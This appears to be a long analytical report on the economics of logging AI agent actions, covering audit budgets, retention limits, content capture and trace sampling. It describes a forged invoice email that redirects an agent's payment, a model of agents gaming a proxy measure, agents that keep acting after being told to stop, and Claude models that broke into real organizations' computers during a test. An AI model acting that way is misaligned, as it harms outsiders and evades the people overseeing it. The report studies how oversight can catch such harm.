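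Suppose there are 1,000 applicants. An auditor who pays per audit can promise to check 26% of high claims, however many there are. If everyone is honest, 500 claims are high and the auditor needs 130 audits. If everyone claimed the higher amount, the auditor would need 260, and lying would still be unprofitable.

An auditor with a fixed budget of 200 audits can't make that promise. If everyone is honest, the audits cover 40% of the 500 high claims, and lying isn't worthwhile. If everyone lies, the same audits cover only 20% of 1,000 high claims, and lying is worthwhile. Either situation can therefore persist. Das and colleagues prove that up to a certain budget, 250 audits here, everyone lying remains a possible outcome no matter how the auditor chooses whom to check.

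The forgers who target the clerk's company are in a similar position to these applicants. If they send more forged invoices when few get caught, a fixed number of reviews covers a shrinking share of them. Honest growth also reduces the share of records read, which would fall from 10% to 1% with ten times as many payments and no more reviewers. AI agents that simply make mistakes do not make more of them because few get caught, so the result matters most where people are trying to exploit an agent.

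A fixed budget also raises the cost of reading an email record when reviewers have no spare time, because the company loses what it would have gained from the payment record they skip. An email would then have to be worth more than $0.25, rather than $0.10, for reviewers to read it. Even a reviewer who cared only about society's interests would read the payments first, since the email is worth only $0.21 to society. The bias against emails would reappear once reviewers had read all the payments and had time left.

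### Whether owners buy too little checking

Several economic models from 2026 apply these ideas to AI, and most suggest that firms will check too little. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time. They expect a growing range of work that firms can automate cheaply but can't afford to check. A firm can then rationally deploy AI for this work without verification, because it keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. In the recording rule, such work has a high *c* and a large *E*.

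Model review might solve this by lowering *c* from $5 to $0.10, but only if the reviewer still catches enough problems. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI systems share blind spots, so using one to check another creates false confidence. If a model reviewer missed so much that *d* for payments fell from 0.5 to 0.1, even the payment record would be worth only $0.05 and would fail the test. How pessimistic to be depends largely on how good model reviewers are, which theory alone can't settle.

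People inside a firm can also check less than its owners want. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who can hand a task to AI and either accept the result or check it. Some delegate too much because they gain little from checking. When the model adds a small reward for checking, more workers check and quality falls in fewer cases, although the benefit varies with their abilities. Logs can have the same problem, because the person who decides whether to keep or read a record may bear almost none of the firm's loss. A manager who would bear 1% of a $5,000 loss has a personal stake of only $0.0025 in the payment record.

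Checking can have benefits besides preventing harm. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) analyzes AI agents that work harder for a bonus, which the firm pays only when it has verified a success. The smallest bonus that works equals the cost of the extra effort divided by the product of the strength of verification and the improvement in the chance of success. If the effort costs $1 and raises that chance by 0.2, the firm must offer $5 with perfect verification and $50 when verification has a strength of 0.1. The paper advises teams against buying more capable models if they can't verify results. If they can, it advises trying stronger incentives on cheap models first. The recording rule leaves out this reason to check, which applies only to firms whose agents respond to bonuses.

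*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, is the exception. It finds that owners do not necessarily buy too little verification. In Pinter's model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it from useful work to scoring well on a measure the owner doesn't value. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that makes diversion less rewarding.

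An owner who verifies more gets more useful work from the agent and expects to profit from it at current wages. But when all owners do this, production expands, firms compete for the same workers, and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable than each owner expected. Because the agents' rewards depend partly on profits, the agents also resume some of their diversion. If diversion carries no wider risk, owners verify too much, and a small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off.

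Pinter then adds a risk that widespread diversion causes a loss across the whole economy. Verification now has a benefit that no single owner takes into account, much like the external harm *E* in the recording rule. This benefit may or may not outweigh the effect on wages. Pinter finds that welfare would rise if firms moved a little spending from AI capacity to verification. The paper's numbers come from asking four language models for plausible values, so they can't show which effect would be larger in a real economy.

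This result is more relevant to a government that wants every firm to check more, because effects that are negligible for one firm can matter when every firm makes the same change. It doesn't help the clerk's company, whose decision about email records has no effect on wages.

Das and colleagues also find that private auditors can check too much. In their simulations, an auditor maximizing its own returns audits more strictly than one maximizing everyone's welfare, including that of applicants. When a false claim costs the auditor money, the applicant gains part of what the auditor loses, and only the second auditor counts that gain.

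The same objection could apply to the clerk's payment, since the thief gains the $5,000 that the company loses. Becker answered that thieves use up time and equipment to steal. If they compete with each other, what they use up is worth roughly as much as what they take, so the victim's loss is a fair first estimate of society's loss. On that view, society gains about as much from the payment record as the company does, as the table assumes.

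### How firms respond when data costs more to hold

These models predict that firms will keep less data when storing it costs more. The GDPR provided a large test of this in May 2018, when it took effect and made personal data more expensive to hold. Firms had to protect the data better and answer customers' requests to correct or delete it, and they faced heavier penalties after a leak.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) measured the response with records from one of the largest cloud-computing providers. The records show how many gigabytes each customer stored every month and how much computing it used. For storage, the paper compared 16,281 firms that had used data centers only in Europe with 16,409 that had used them only in the United States, from July 2015 to March 2020. It allowed for different trends across industries and between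 heavy and light users. Storage had followed similar trends in the two groups before the law took effect.

In the first year under the GDPR, the European firms stored 12.9% less data relative to the American firms, and in the second year 25.7% less. These estimates are differences in logarithms, and the second corresponds to an ordinary fall of about 23%. The European firms' relative use of computing fell by 7.8% and then 15.4%, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign that firms did more than delete unused files. The European firms may have deleted nothing and just added data more slowly than the American firms.

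The researchers also considered other explanations. European firms might have moved their data to another provider or to their own machines, but the results were similar for firms that used only this provider and for start-ups, which seldom own servers. Storage prices did not rise in Europe relative to the United States. The comparison excludes multinational firms, so it does not show whether they moved data out of Europe.

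Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law had the same effect as a 22.4% rise in the cost of data. They inferred that figure from the firms' own cutbacks, so it can't be combined with the fall in storage to work out how sensitive firms are to prices. Their separate estimates from ordinary changes in cloud prices are more useful for that, and imply that doubling the price of data relative to computing would reduce the amount of data per unit of computing by about 20% in manufacturing and 26% in software.

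The total production costs of these firms rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, depending on the industry, yet the firms responded by making large cuts in their data. Agent logs often cost less than 1% as much as the model calls they record, but a small share of the budget evidently does not protect data from cuts. Manufacturers cut their storage the most, by 40.4% in the second year, although their estimated cost increase was the smallest. Demirer and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that data is less essential to what manufacturers do. Many firms might also consider an agent's logs less essential when the agent seems to be working.

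The study is only indirect evidence about logs, because the researchers could see how much data firms stored but not what the data was. Firms may have cut their logs first, since customers would not notice. Or they may have spared them, because the GDPR requires firms to keep records of how they process personal data and to report breaches promptly. The study's data also ends before firms began to use AI agents widely.

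A direct test would compare how many records the same firms keep of each class of agent action before and after logging prices change. LangSmith's price per trace, for example, appears to have doubled during 2026. If firms follow the recording rule, a price increase should make them drop records of actions that mainly harm outsiders, such as the emails, and keep records of the payments. If they cut all classes by about the same proportion, they are probably cutting to fit a budget, and the rule explains little about which records are missing.

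## Limits on the number, age and content of records

Many firms rely on fixed limits, such as a maximum number of records, a deletion date or a default that leaves out the text. Few work out the value of each record before deciding whether to keep it. The limits don't depend on how much harm an action could do, but they still remove records of some kinds of action more than others.

### Caps on the number of records

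LangSmith, for example, accepts at most 25,000 events in one trace and rejects any that arrive later, according to its maker, LangChain. LangChain calls each event a "run", but this report uses that word for the agent's whole task. The 1,000-event runs described earlier are far below the cap. An agent that produced one event every ten seconds would reach it after almost three days, and fifty agents sharing one trace would reach it after 500 events each.

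The agent keeps working after its trace reaches the cap, so the log omits the end of the run. In the clerk's run, the payment was the seventh of eight events, after the agent had read the email and looked up the supplier. If longer runs also begin with research and end with action, the log will include the research but not the actions. Developers can avoid this by starting a new trace for each stage of the work, but LangSmith charges per trace, so combining the stages costs less. A firm that put all its eight-event payments into a single trace would reach the cap after 3,125 payments.

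LangSmith also limits how many events and how much data a customer can send per clock hour. Creating an event and updating it in the same hour counts as two events. Its size is also counted both times, so an event that starts at 2 MB and grows to 3 MB uses 5 MB of the allowance. Steps with a lot of content therefore use up the data limit fastest.

The hourly limits apply to the whole organization, so one faulty agent can cause other agents' records to be rejected. Suppose a firm is allowed to send 100,000 events an hour and normally sends 60,000. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and adds 200,000, the service rejects 160,000 events, some of which may come from the agent that pays invoices. LangChain's software retries rejected records automatically. With 40,000 events of spare capacity in each later hour, it would need four hours to clear the backlog. LangChain warns that if the overload lasts,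 the backlog may exhaust the retries. Records are then lost, so gaps are most likely in the hours when agents misbehave on a large scale.

A monthly cap on traces can leave the end of the month unrecorded. A personal LangSmith account without a credit card can record 5,000 traces a month, according to LangChain's *Manage billing in your account*. Paying customers can set their own limit, and LangSmith rejects any traces beyond it. If a firm sets a limit of 30,000 and its agents make 45,000 runs at a steady pace over a 30-day month, the log stops after day 20. The firm records two-thirds of its runs, but none from the last ten days. A company that pays its suppliers at the end of the month would lose the records of nearly all those payments, and a dishonest employee could predict the gap.

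A cap on how many traces are kept longer can stop automated review. LangSmith deletes ordinary traces after 14 days and "extended" traces after 180, and customers can cap the number of extended traces. Automated evaluators extend every trace they score unless the customer turns this off. Once the customer reaches the cap, LangChain blocks any evaluator or automatic rule that would extend another trace. Suppose a firm has 10,000 runs a month, scores them all and allows 2,000 extended traces. Its evaluator stops after six days, and no model checks the traces from the other 24. In the coverage formula, the firm set the cap to control *k*, the share of records that survive, but the cap has reduced *v*, the share that reviewers read.

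Long conversations can use up this allowance quickly. LangSmith can group related traces into a thread, and a rule that matches the thread extends the retention of every trace in it. One matching conversation with 200 traces would use a tenth of the firm's allowance.

The firm can keep its evaluator running and turn off the extension, but then a trace that the evaluator marks as suspicious disappears after 14 days like any other. A second rule could extend only some traces, and LangChain suggests those with errors or a particular label. The run with the forged invoice had no errors, so a rule for errors would miss it, but a rule that extended every trace labeled as a payment would keep it.

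### How long records last

When a LangSmith trace expires, the customer loses access to the prompts and outputs, and LangChain deletes them shortly afterward. Some data about the trace survives, so the customer's monitoring graphs stay accurate. A company could still see on a graph that its agent made 1,000 payments in March, but could no longer check where the money went. Before a trace expires, customers can copy chosen inputs and outputs into a dataset, which LangSmith keeps indefinitely.

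Since September 14, 2026, 180 days has also been the longest retention period that customers of LangChain's hosted service can choose for new traces. A firm that needs to keep records longer has to export them or run its own logging system.

The company that supplies the model may hold another copy of what the agent read and wrote. OpenAI's terms for developers and Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *How long do you store my organization's data?* give the main retention periods.

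| What the customer uses | What the provider keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary model calls | logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and responses | up to 30 days by default |
| OpenAI, hosted agents | the stored state of the agent's work | until the customer deletes it |
| Anthropic, ordinary model calls | prompts and outputs | deleted within 30 days |
| Anthropic, its most capable models | prompts and outputs | at least 30 days by default |
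| Anthropic, hosted agents | session transcripts | until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic, content flagged as possible misuse | prompts and outputs | up to 2 years |

Both companies also offer approved customers zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts or responses after answering a request, apart from exceptions such as legal duties. OpenAI's hosted agents are not eligible, and Anthropic's are eligible only if the customer hosts them. A firm that builds its own agent on ordinary model calls can therefore arrange for zero data retention, while an agent that can send the same payments but runs on the provider's hosted service leaves a transcript that lasts until someone deletes it.

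The provider's copy is a poor substitute for the firm's own log. OpenAI keeps its abuse logs to enforce its own rules, and a provider sees only what passes through the model. It may receive the agent's instruction to pay and the tool's reply, but not the bank's record of the transfer. OpenAI gives large customers separate compliance logs, which also last 30 days, and advises those who want to keep them longer to download them continuously.

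Anthropic's 30-day minimum retention period for its most capable models is a recent exception to the trend toward keeping less data. It began in June 2026 and applied to six models by November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work, and each can look harmless by itself.

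The decision was commercially risky. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic expected it to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI soon announced a way to keep offering zero retention on its advanced models. A provider that keeps records to protect outsiders bears the whole cost of losing customers, while the outsiders get much of the benefit. The clerk's company drops its email records because of the same gap between private and social value.

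### How long harm goes unnoticed

Whether 14, 30 or 180 days is long enough depends on how quickly people discover harm. A simple model assumes that an undiscovered harm has the same chance of coming to light every day. If the average delay is *m* days, that chance is about 1/*m* a day, and the share still undiscovered after *T* days is exp(−*T*/*m*). The share that people discover before the firm deletes the record is therefore

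1 − exp(−*T*/*m*)

With an average delay of 60 days, keeping records for 14 days catches 21% of harms and keeping them for 180 days catches 95%.

Studies of computer break-ins provide real delays for the formula. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary of IBM's annual survey, gives an average of 183 days to identify a breach. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days between an intruder's arrival and discovery, based on 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Under the model, the median is 0.693 times the mean, so the mean would be about 20 days.

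| Records kept for | Mean delay 20 days (Mandiant, all intrusions) | Mean delay 60 days (assumed) | Mean delay 183 days (IBM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 50% | 21% | 7% |
| 30 days | 77% | 39% | 15% |
| 90 days | 99% | 78% | 39% |
| 180 days | almost 100% | 95% | 63% |

The two sources' figures differ widely, partly because they count different things. Mandiant's median covers both criminals who want to cause damage quickly and intruders who want to stay hidden. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers who get remote jobs under false identities. That implies a mean of 176 days, close to IBM's figure, and 14 days of records would cover only 8% of such cases. Short retention is therefore enough for harm that quickly becomes obvious, but not for harm that someone is trying to hide.

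To catch 95% of harms, a firm has to keep its records for about three times the average delay. With IBM's figure, that is 549 days, three times the longest period LangSmith offers. A firm that discovers a breach within the retention period must still copy the records right away. If it keeps records for 180 days and finds the breach on day 170, it has ten days left to copy them, and the firms in IBM's survey took another 64 days on average to contain a breach after identifying it.

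The formula also treats harm as instantaneous, but an intrusion can last for months. By the time someone discovers it, the oldest records may be gone. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gave intruders access to network devices for nearly 400 days in some cases. Firms that kept logs for the usual 90 days could not find out how the intruders had got in. Similarly, if a forged email changed an agent's stored instructions, a firm might have records of last week's bad payments but not of the email that caused them.

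For many agent mistakes, the chance of discovery changes over time. If the clerk's supplier gives customers 30 days to pay, it has no reason to complain before then. A 14-day log would catch almost none of these harms, even if the average delay were short enough for the formula to predict a good result. A 60-day log might catch nearly all of them. For payments, the firm could set retention by its invoice terms instead of the formula.

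The break-in figures may understate or overstate how long agents' mistakes go unnoticed. They include only breaches that somebody eventually found, which makes the average time to discovery too short. But an agent that makes an honest mistake doesn't try to hide it as an intruder would, so its mistakes may come to light sooner. Even so, the people affected can complain only if they notice, and firms often depend on others to tell them. In 48% of Mandiant's cases, the organization did not find the first evidence itself.

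Harmful actions by agents can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude models were supposed to attack fictional companies inside a closed test system. The system was connected to the internet by mistake, and the models broke into the computers of three real organizations. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them 85 to 114 days later, on July 24. It found them because a similar disclosure by OpenAI had led it to review 141,006 recorded runs, six of which were involved. The two organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

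A 30-day limit would have deleted the April records of the earliest incidents before anyone had reason to read them in July. The formula assumes that the harm would still have been discovered later, for example through a supplier's complaint. Here Anthropic discovered the harm through the log, so deleting those records might have left it undiscovered. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, the review took only two days.

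### Leaving out the text

A record kept for years may still not contain what the agent read or wrote. Content capture is off by default in OpenTelemetry's conventions. The default also leaves out the details that the agent sends to a tool, such as an account number, and the tool definitions, which describe the tools available to the model and how to use them.

OpenTelemetry gives two main reasons for leaving material out of records. It warns that messages and tool results are likely to contain sensitive information, and it leaves out tool definitions because of their size. An older OpenTelemetry text lists data size and the risk of slowing down the application as separate concerns.

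An account number is sensitive but takes only a few bytes. Tool definitions usually contain no personal data but can be long, and software often sends the same ones with every model call. If an agent has 20 tools with 2 KB definitions, the log of a run with 32 model calls would contain 1.28 MB of definitions. Storing them once and referring to them by a version number would take about 40 KB. The invoice email is both long and sensitive, so reducing its size would save storage without making it less sensitive.

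Cheaper storage and better engineering can therefore allow logs to include tool definitions again, which an investigator would need to know whether the payment tool's definition included an instruction to check new account numbers first. They do little to make the email easier to keep, because its privacy risk doesn't fall with the price of storage.

Some firms shorten the text instead of leaving it out. OpenTelemetry lets recording tools truncate individual messages, and some logging services limit the size of each entry. Truncation can lose evidence that comes at the end. Payment details are often at the bottom of an invoice, so a log that keeps only the first 1,000 characters could omit the thief's account number.

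For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing message content separately and putting a reference to it in the trace. An engineer can then see the sequence of steps without having access to the messages. If the trace is kept for 180 days but the separate store deletes its content after 30, the reference points to deleted content for the remaining 150 days. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry had not defined a common format for these references, so a firm that changed its logging software might have to rebuild them.

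Recording the full content still would not answer every question about the payment. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo point out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorized the recipient, which policy allowed the message or who could retract it. A record of changes to a program can preserve every edit without showing why the agent was allowed to touch a shared file. Engineers looking for a fault can do without this information because they mainly want to know what the software did.

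The clerk asked the agent to pay the supplier, but that request did not authorize a payment to the account in the forged email. With full content, an investigator could see that the account number came from the email, but could not tell whether company policy allowed the agent to pay an account it had never used before, or whether anyone was supposed to approve the change. Of the 63 papers and documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only 17 clearly described the limits of an agent's authority. More than twice as many clearly described its traces.

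The missing facts (the approver's name, the policy version and the time of approval) might take up 300 bytes per payment. For a million payments that is 0.3 GB, which AWS would ingest for $0.15, so firms probably don't leave them out to save money. Their software may never have collected them, because its designers built the log for debugging.

### The case for keeping less

Storing every word would create privacy and security risks. An agent with access to a mailbox reads messages from customers, suppliers and employees' families, none of whom agreed to have their words logged. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a detailed log can expose private records, passwords and other credentials to developers and auditors who do not need them. Only 9 of the 63 documents in their study dealt clearly with privacy or surveillance.

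Employees have a particular reason to object. A complete log of the clerk's agent also records what the clerk asked for, when, and how long the clerk took to approve each step, so a manager could use it to rank clerks by speed. Shi and DiFranzo cite earlier research in which record-keeping meant for accountability raised surveillance concerns and led to resistance. If more recording led clerks to give work to a personal assistant that the company does not log, the company's logs would cover less of their work.

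Stored records can also be stolen. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) covers 602 organizations that had suffered breaches, which cost $4.99 million on average. About one in five reported an attack on its AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper controls on access to AI. Because the sample includes only breached organizations, the figures do not show how common such attacks are among firms in general, but they suggest that many firms would not protect a detailed agent log well.

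Longer retention increases this exposure steadily, but each added day brings less benefit. A firm with 1,000 runs a day holds 14,000 runs under 14-day retention and 180,000 under 180-day retention, so a leak could expose almost 13 times as many. With IBM's average delay, the first 180 days of retention catch 63% of harms. Extending retention to a year doubles the number of runs at risk and catches another 23% of harms.

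This makes it possible to calculate when a firm should delete a record. Let *V* be the expected worth of a record that still exists when someone discovers the harm, and let *a* be the cost of holding it for one day. The firm gains *V*(1 − exp(−*T*/*m*)) and pays *aT*. The difference is greatest at

*T* = *m* × ln(*V*/(*am*))

If *V* is less than *am*, the firm does best by keeping nothing.

To continue with the figures invented earlier for the clerk's company, suppose that the risk of a leak costs $0.05 per run per year, that the average delay is 183 days, and that the company opens a record only after a complaint, which saves 10% of the loss. A payment record is then worth $0.05, and the best retention period is 126 days. An email record is worth $0.042 to society, so the best period for society is 94 days, but it is worth only $0.002 to the company, which would delete it at once. Counting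 what customers would lose in a leak would shorten the periods that are best for society.

Privacy is therefore a good reason to delete records eventually, and the right time to do so depends on the class of action. But a firm that would rather not have the evidence can also use privacy as a respectable excuse. The company in this example can truthfully say that deleting its email records protects its customers' privacy, even though those customers would be better off if it kept the records for three months.

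### Limiting who can read the record

The usual reply to the privacy argument is that a firm can keep a fuller record and restrict who sees it, as Shi and DiFranzo propose. The supplier with the missing payment could receive the entry for that payment, including the account number, without seeing the rest of the mailbox. An engineer fixing a slow tool could see timings but no text.

Anthropic says that, by default, none of its staff can read the conversations it must keep for 30 days, and that human review is possible only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags something. It says a small group of approved reviewers does the reading, and each time they open a conversation, this is recorded in a log that they can't alter.

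Many customers still did not want Anthropic to hold the data. After consulting more than 100 of them, including large American banks, the company designed a system that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems scan a moving window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberweapons. They send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the content. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who use their own cloud accounts pay for storage.

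OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works in a similar way. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI staff learn what type of activity a warning concerns but cannot see the prompts and responses behind it. OpenAI's existing checks under zero retention examine each interaction separately, so they can miss risks that develop during a task, such as an agent that continues to act after someone has told it to stop. Private Safety Processing compares related interactions to find such patterns. OpenAI's terms also let it withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model after written notice.

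These systems weaken the claim that a firm must choose between privacy and oversight. Two competing companies that had disagreed over retention both concluded that automated checks need records of past activity, but that the provider's staff do not need to read them. However, the designs were new in 2026, and the companies' descriptions do not show how much misuse the checks catch.

Restricted access also depends on controls that IBM found missing at most of the organizations whose AI was attacked. A firm with weak controls might protect people better by deleting the text early. Small firms may have weak controls more often, because they need staff to manage the keys, decide who may open which records and check for misuse.

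Moving the records to the customer also changes who can use them. Anthropic's system scans for serious misuse of its models, so a single payment to the wrong account would probably not trigger a warning. If it did, the warning would go to the clerk's company. The supplier would still have to ask that company for the record, and only the company would have the key.

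## Keeping only a sample of runs

A firm can also shrink its log by sampling, which means keeping complete traces of some runs and none of the others. It can then estimate how often common problems happen without paying to store every run. But the sample is unlikely to include any particular run, such as the payment to the thief, and some ways of choosing the sample make including it even less likely.

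### Deciding before the run begins

Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace at the start of a run, before anyone knows how the run will end. According to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, the most common method needs only the trace's identifier and the share of traces the firm wants to keep. In a typical version, the software converts the identifier into an effectively random number between 0 and 1. If the firm wants 5% of its traces, the software keeps those with a number below 0.05. Every machine involved in a run gets the same number from the identifier, so they all keep their part of the trace or all drop it.

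Head sampling is cheap because the software never creates most of the records and doesn't have to hold traces in memory while deciding which to keep. A 1% sample cuts the cost of creating, sending and storing traces by about 99%. But the decision to keep a trace can't depend on anything that happens during the run, so head sampling alone can't guarantee that a firm keeps every trace containing an error.

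Google was an early large-scale user of head sampling. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that at first kept an average of one trace in 1,024 across all of the company's software. The main reason was speed, since one web search could involve thousands of machines and users notice delays. Tracing every request in a search cluster made the average response take 16.3% longer, while tracing one in 16 added 2.1%, which was within the margin of error.

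Storage was another reason to sample. Even after sampling, Google's clusters produced more than a terabyte of trace data a day, and engineers wanted to keep it for at least two weeks. Dapper therefore sampled a second time before storing anything, again using the trace identifier so that it kept or dropped whole traces.

The delay from logging is a much weaker reason to sample agent runs. Dapper took about 200 nanoseconds to create an event. At that rate, creating 1,000 events would add 0.2 milliseconds to a run, plus some time for writing to disk, while a single call to a large model often takes a second or more.

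Sigelman and colleagues argue that such a small sample is enough for a busy service, because a notable pattern that appears once "will surface thousands of times". At a sampling rate of one in 1,024, a pattern that occurs 5,000 times has a 99% chance of leaving at least one trace. They recognized that sampling might miss important events in quieter services, and Google was introducing adaptive sampling, which aims for a fixed number of traces per unit of time, so that quiet services keep a larger share of their traces than busy ones.

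With adaptive sampling, a service also keeps the smallest share of its traces when it is busiest. Suppose the clerk's company aims to keep 100 traces an hour. It would keep half of them in an hour with 200 runs, but only 1% in an hour with 10,000. If it pays most of its suppliers on the last day of the month, the trace of each of those payments is less likely than usual to be kept.

### What a random sample can show

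If a firm keeps each trace with probability *p*, the chance that it keeps at least one of *n* harmful runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of runs kept | 1 harmful run | 10 harmful runs | 100 harmful runs | 1,000 harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If a firm keeps a 1% sample of runs, a fault has to cause about 300 harmful runs before the firm has a 95% chance of having at least one of them on record. That may be acceptable when the harm is a slow database query, but it is much less acceptable when the harm is a payment to a thief.

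A sample also helps any one victim less than the table suggests. If the supplier complains about a missing payment, an investigator needs the trace of that payment, and a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it, however many other payments went wrong. In the earlier example, a 1% head sample would cut the company's chance of still holding a usable record when the supplier complained from 45% to 0.45%.

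Harm that develops over several runs is even harder to reconstruct. Suppose that on Monday an agent reads the forged email and changes the supplier's account number in the company database. On Tuesday another run approves an invoice, and on Friday a third sends the money. If the company samples each run separately at 10%, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping all three traces and a 27% chance of keeping at least one. But a single trace can be misleading. Friday's, for example, would show an agent correctly paying the account listed in the database.

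The company could improve these odds by computing the random number from the supplier's identifier instead of the trace's. It would then keep or drop all runs for a supplier together, so it would have the full chain one time in ten. But it would never record runs for the suppliers it left out unless it changed the selection regularly. Its estimates would also be less precise, because runs for the same supplier tend to resemble each other.

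Random samples measure common problems very well. If 5% of an agent's runs fail, a random sample of 1,000 runs will usually give an estimate between 3.6% and 6.4%. The precision is almost the same whether the sample comes from 100,000 runs or 10 million. For this reason, 1% or less of a large system's data can often represent the rest very accurately, according to OpenTelemetry. A random sample may be enough for a firm that wants to know which tool is slow or whether a new version of its agent fails more often.

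The same sample is unlikely to include rare harm. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, 1,000 sampled runs will contain no harmful run about 90% of the time. If the share of bad runs is *x*, the chance of finding none in 1,000 is (1 − *x*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *x* is about 0.3%. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random traces and finds nothing wrong can therefore be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of all runs are bad, which still allows about 300 bad payments in 100,000. This assumes that the reviewer recognizes every bad run. A reviewer who misses half of them can rule out only rates above about 0.6%.

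### Deciding after the run ends

Tail sampling keeps or discards a run's trace based on what happened in the run. Every machine records all its events and sends them to a collector, which holds them until the trace seems complete. The collector then stores or discards the trace according to the firm's rules. OpenTelemetry's example rules include keeping every trace with an error, choosing traces by duration, and keeping more traces from newly installed software.

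A firm that uses tail sampling still pays to create, send and temporarily hold every trace, and saves only on what comes afterward. In *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2023), Zhang, Xie and colleagues measured what happens when there are too many traces to hold. They built a test system of 93 services modeled on traffic at Alibaba, and randomly marked 1% of requests as the unusual ones an engineer would want to see. At 1,000 requests per second, tail sampling kept complete traces of nearly all the marked requests. At 2,000 it kept 71%, and at 3,000 only 28%, because the overloaded machines dropped parts of traces. At the highest load, it kept fewer than a 1% head sample did.

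OpenTelemetry warns that tail sampling can require dozens or even hundreds of machines, and that a collector may have to switch to a simpler method when it can't keep up. Some firms reduce the load by applying head sampling first. A rule to keep every error then applies only to the runs that head sampling kept, so a firm that starts with a 10% sample keeps about 10% of its errors.

Agents produce fewer runs than web services, so overload is less likely, but their runs last much longer. A collector can't easily detect when a trace is complete, so it waits for a set time. Zhang and colleagues give OpenTelemetry's default as 30 seconds. If the wait starts with the first event, the collector decides whether to keep an hour-long run based on its first 30 seconds, which may be long before the agent sends any money.

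A longer wait requires more memory. With λ runs per second, a wait of *W* seconds and *s* megabytes per run, the collector may have to hold up to λ*Ws* megabytes. At ten runs per second and 1 MB per run, that is 300 MB for a 30-second wait and 36 GB for an hour. Many firms could afford the extra memory, but someone there has to notice that the default wait is too short.

### Harm that looks like success

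Tail sampling is better than head sampling at finding problems that leave an obvious sign. The usual rules keep runs that were slow or had errors, and a firm that uses agents might also keep runs that used an unusual number of tokens. The run that paid the thief would meet none of these conditions. An agent that noticed the new account number and checked it would have made extra model calls and taken longer, so these rules could keep its run and discard the one that paid the thief.

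The rules can also mislead people who read the log. Suppose a firm makes 100,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful. It keeps all 3,000 runs that were slow or had errors, plus a random 1% of the other 97,000. If 10 of the harmful runs are among the 3,000 and the other 90 look routine, the firm keeps all 10 but, on average, 0.9 of the 90. Only 10% of the harmful runs were slow or had errors, but those runs make up more than 90% of the harmful runs in the log, so engineers reading it might conclude that the rules work well.

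Engineers can correct for this by giving each trace a weight. A routine trace that the firm had a 1% chance of keeping counts as 100 runs, and one it was certain to keep counts as one. Dapper stored the sampling probability with each trace for this purpose. On average, weighting gives the right total of 100 harmful runs, but there is a 40% chance that the firm keeps none of the 90 routine-looking ones, in which case the estimate is ten. Weighting could not have corrected the bias if the firm had kept no random sample of ordinary runs.

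A better rule for the clerk's company would be to keep the trace of every payment to an account the agent has not used before. OpenTelemetry supports rules like this as long as the trace includes the detail the rule depends on. With content capture off, the trace might not include the account number, so the developers would have to add a label for new accounts. Such rules work only for harm that the company expects, so they would not help with a kind of harmful email that nobody had thought of.

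### Going back for the trace

Zhang and colleagues designed Hindsight to find unusual traces without the overhead of tail sampling. Each machine writes all its trace data to its own memory and sends nothing until a program detects a symptom, such as an error or a long delay. The symptom triggers a search for the rest of the trace. Each machine has noted which other machines took part in the request, and the system follows these notes to collect every part. If nothing triggers a search, new data eventually overwrites the old. Zhang and colleagues call this retroactive sampling and compare it to a car's dashboard camera, which saves the last hour of footage after a sudden jolt.

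In the test with 93 services, Hindsight kept 99% to 100% of the marked requests at every load and reduced the system's maximum throughput by less than 3.5%. It can also save the traces of requests that came just before the one with the symptom. In one test, a different request triggered the search, and Hindsight recovered the ten resource-intensive requests that had caused a queue to build up.

These results show that Hindsight can retrieve a trace once a program triggers the retrieval, but not that a program can detect harm, because the researchers marked the unusual requests themselves in the main test. Hindsight is meant for problems that software can detect soon after their cause. With the default 1 GB of memory on each machine, it keeps data for about a minute. The supplier's complaint might arrive 30 days later, and no program would have detected anything wrong before then.

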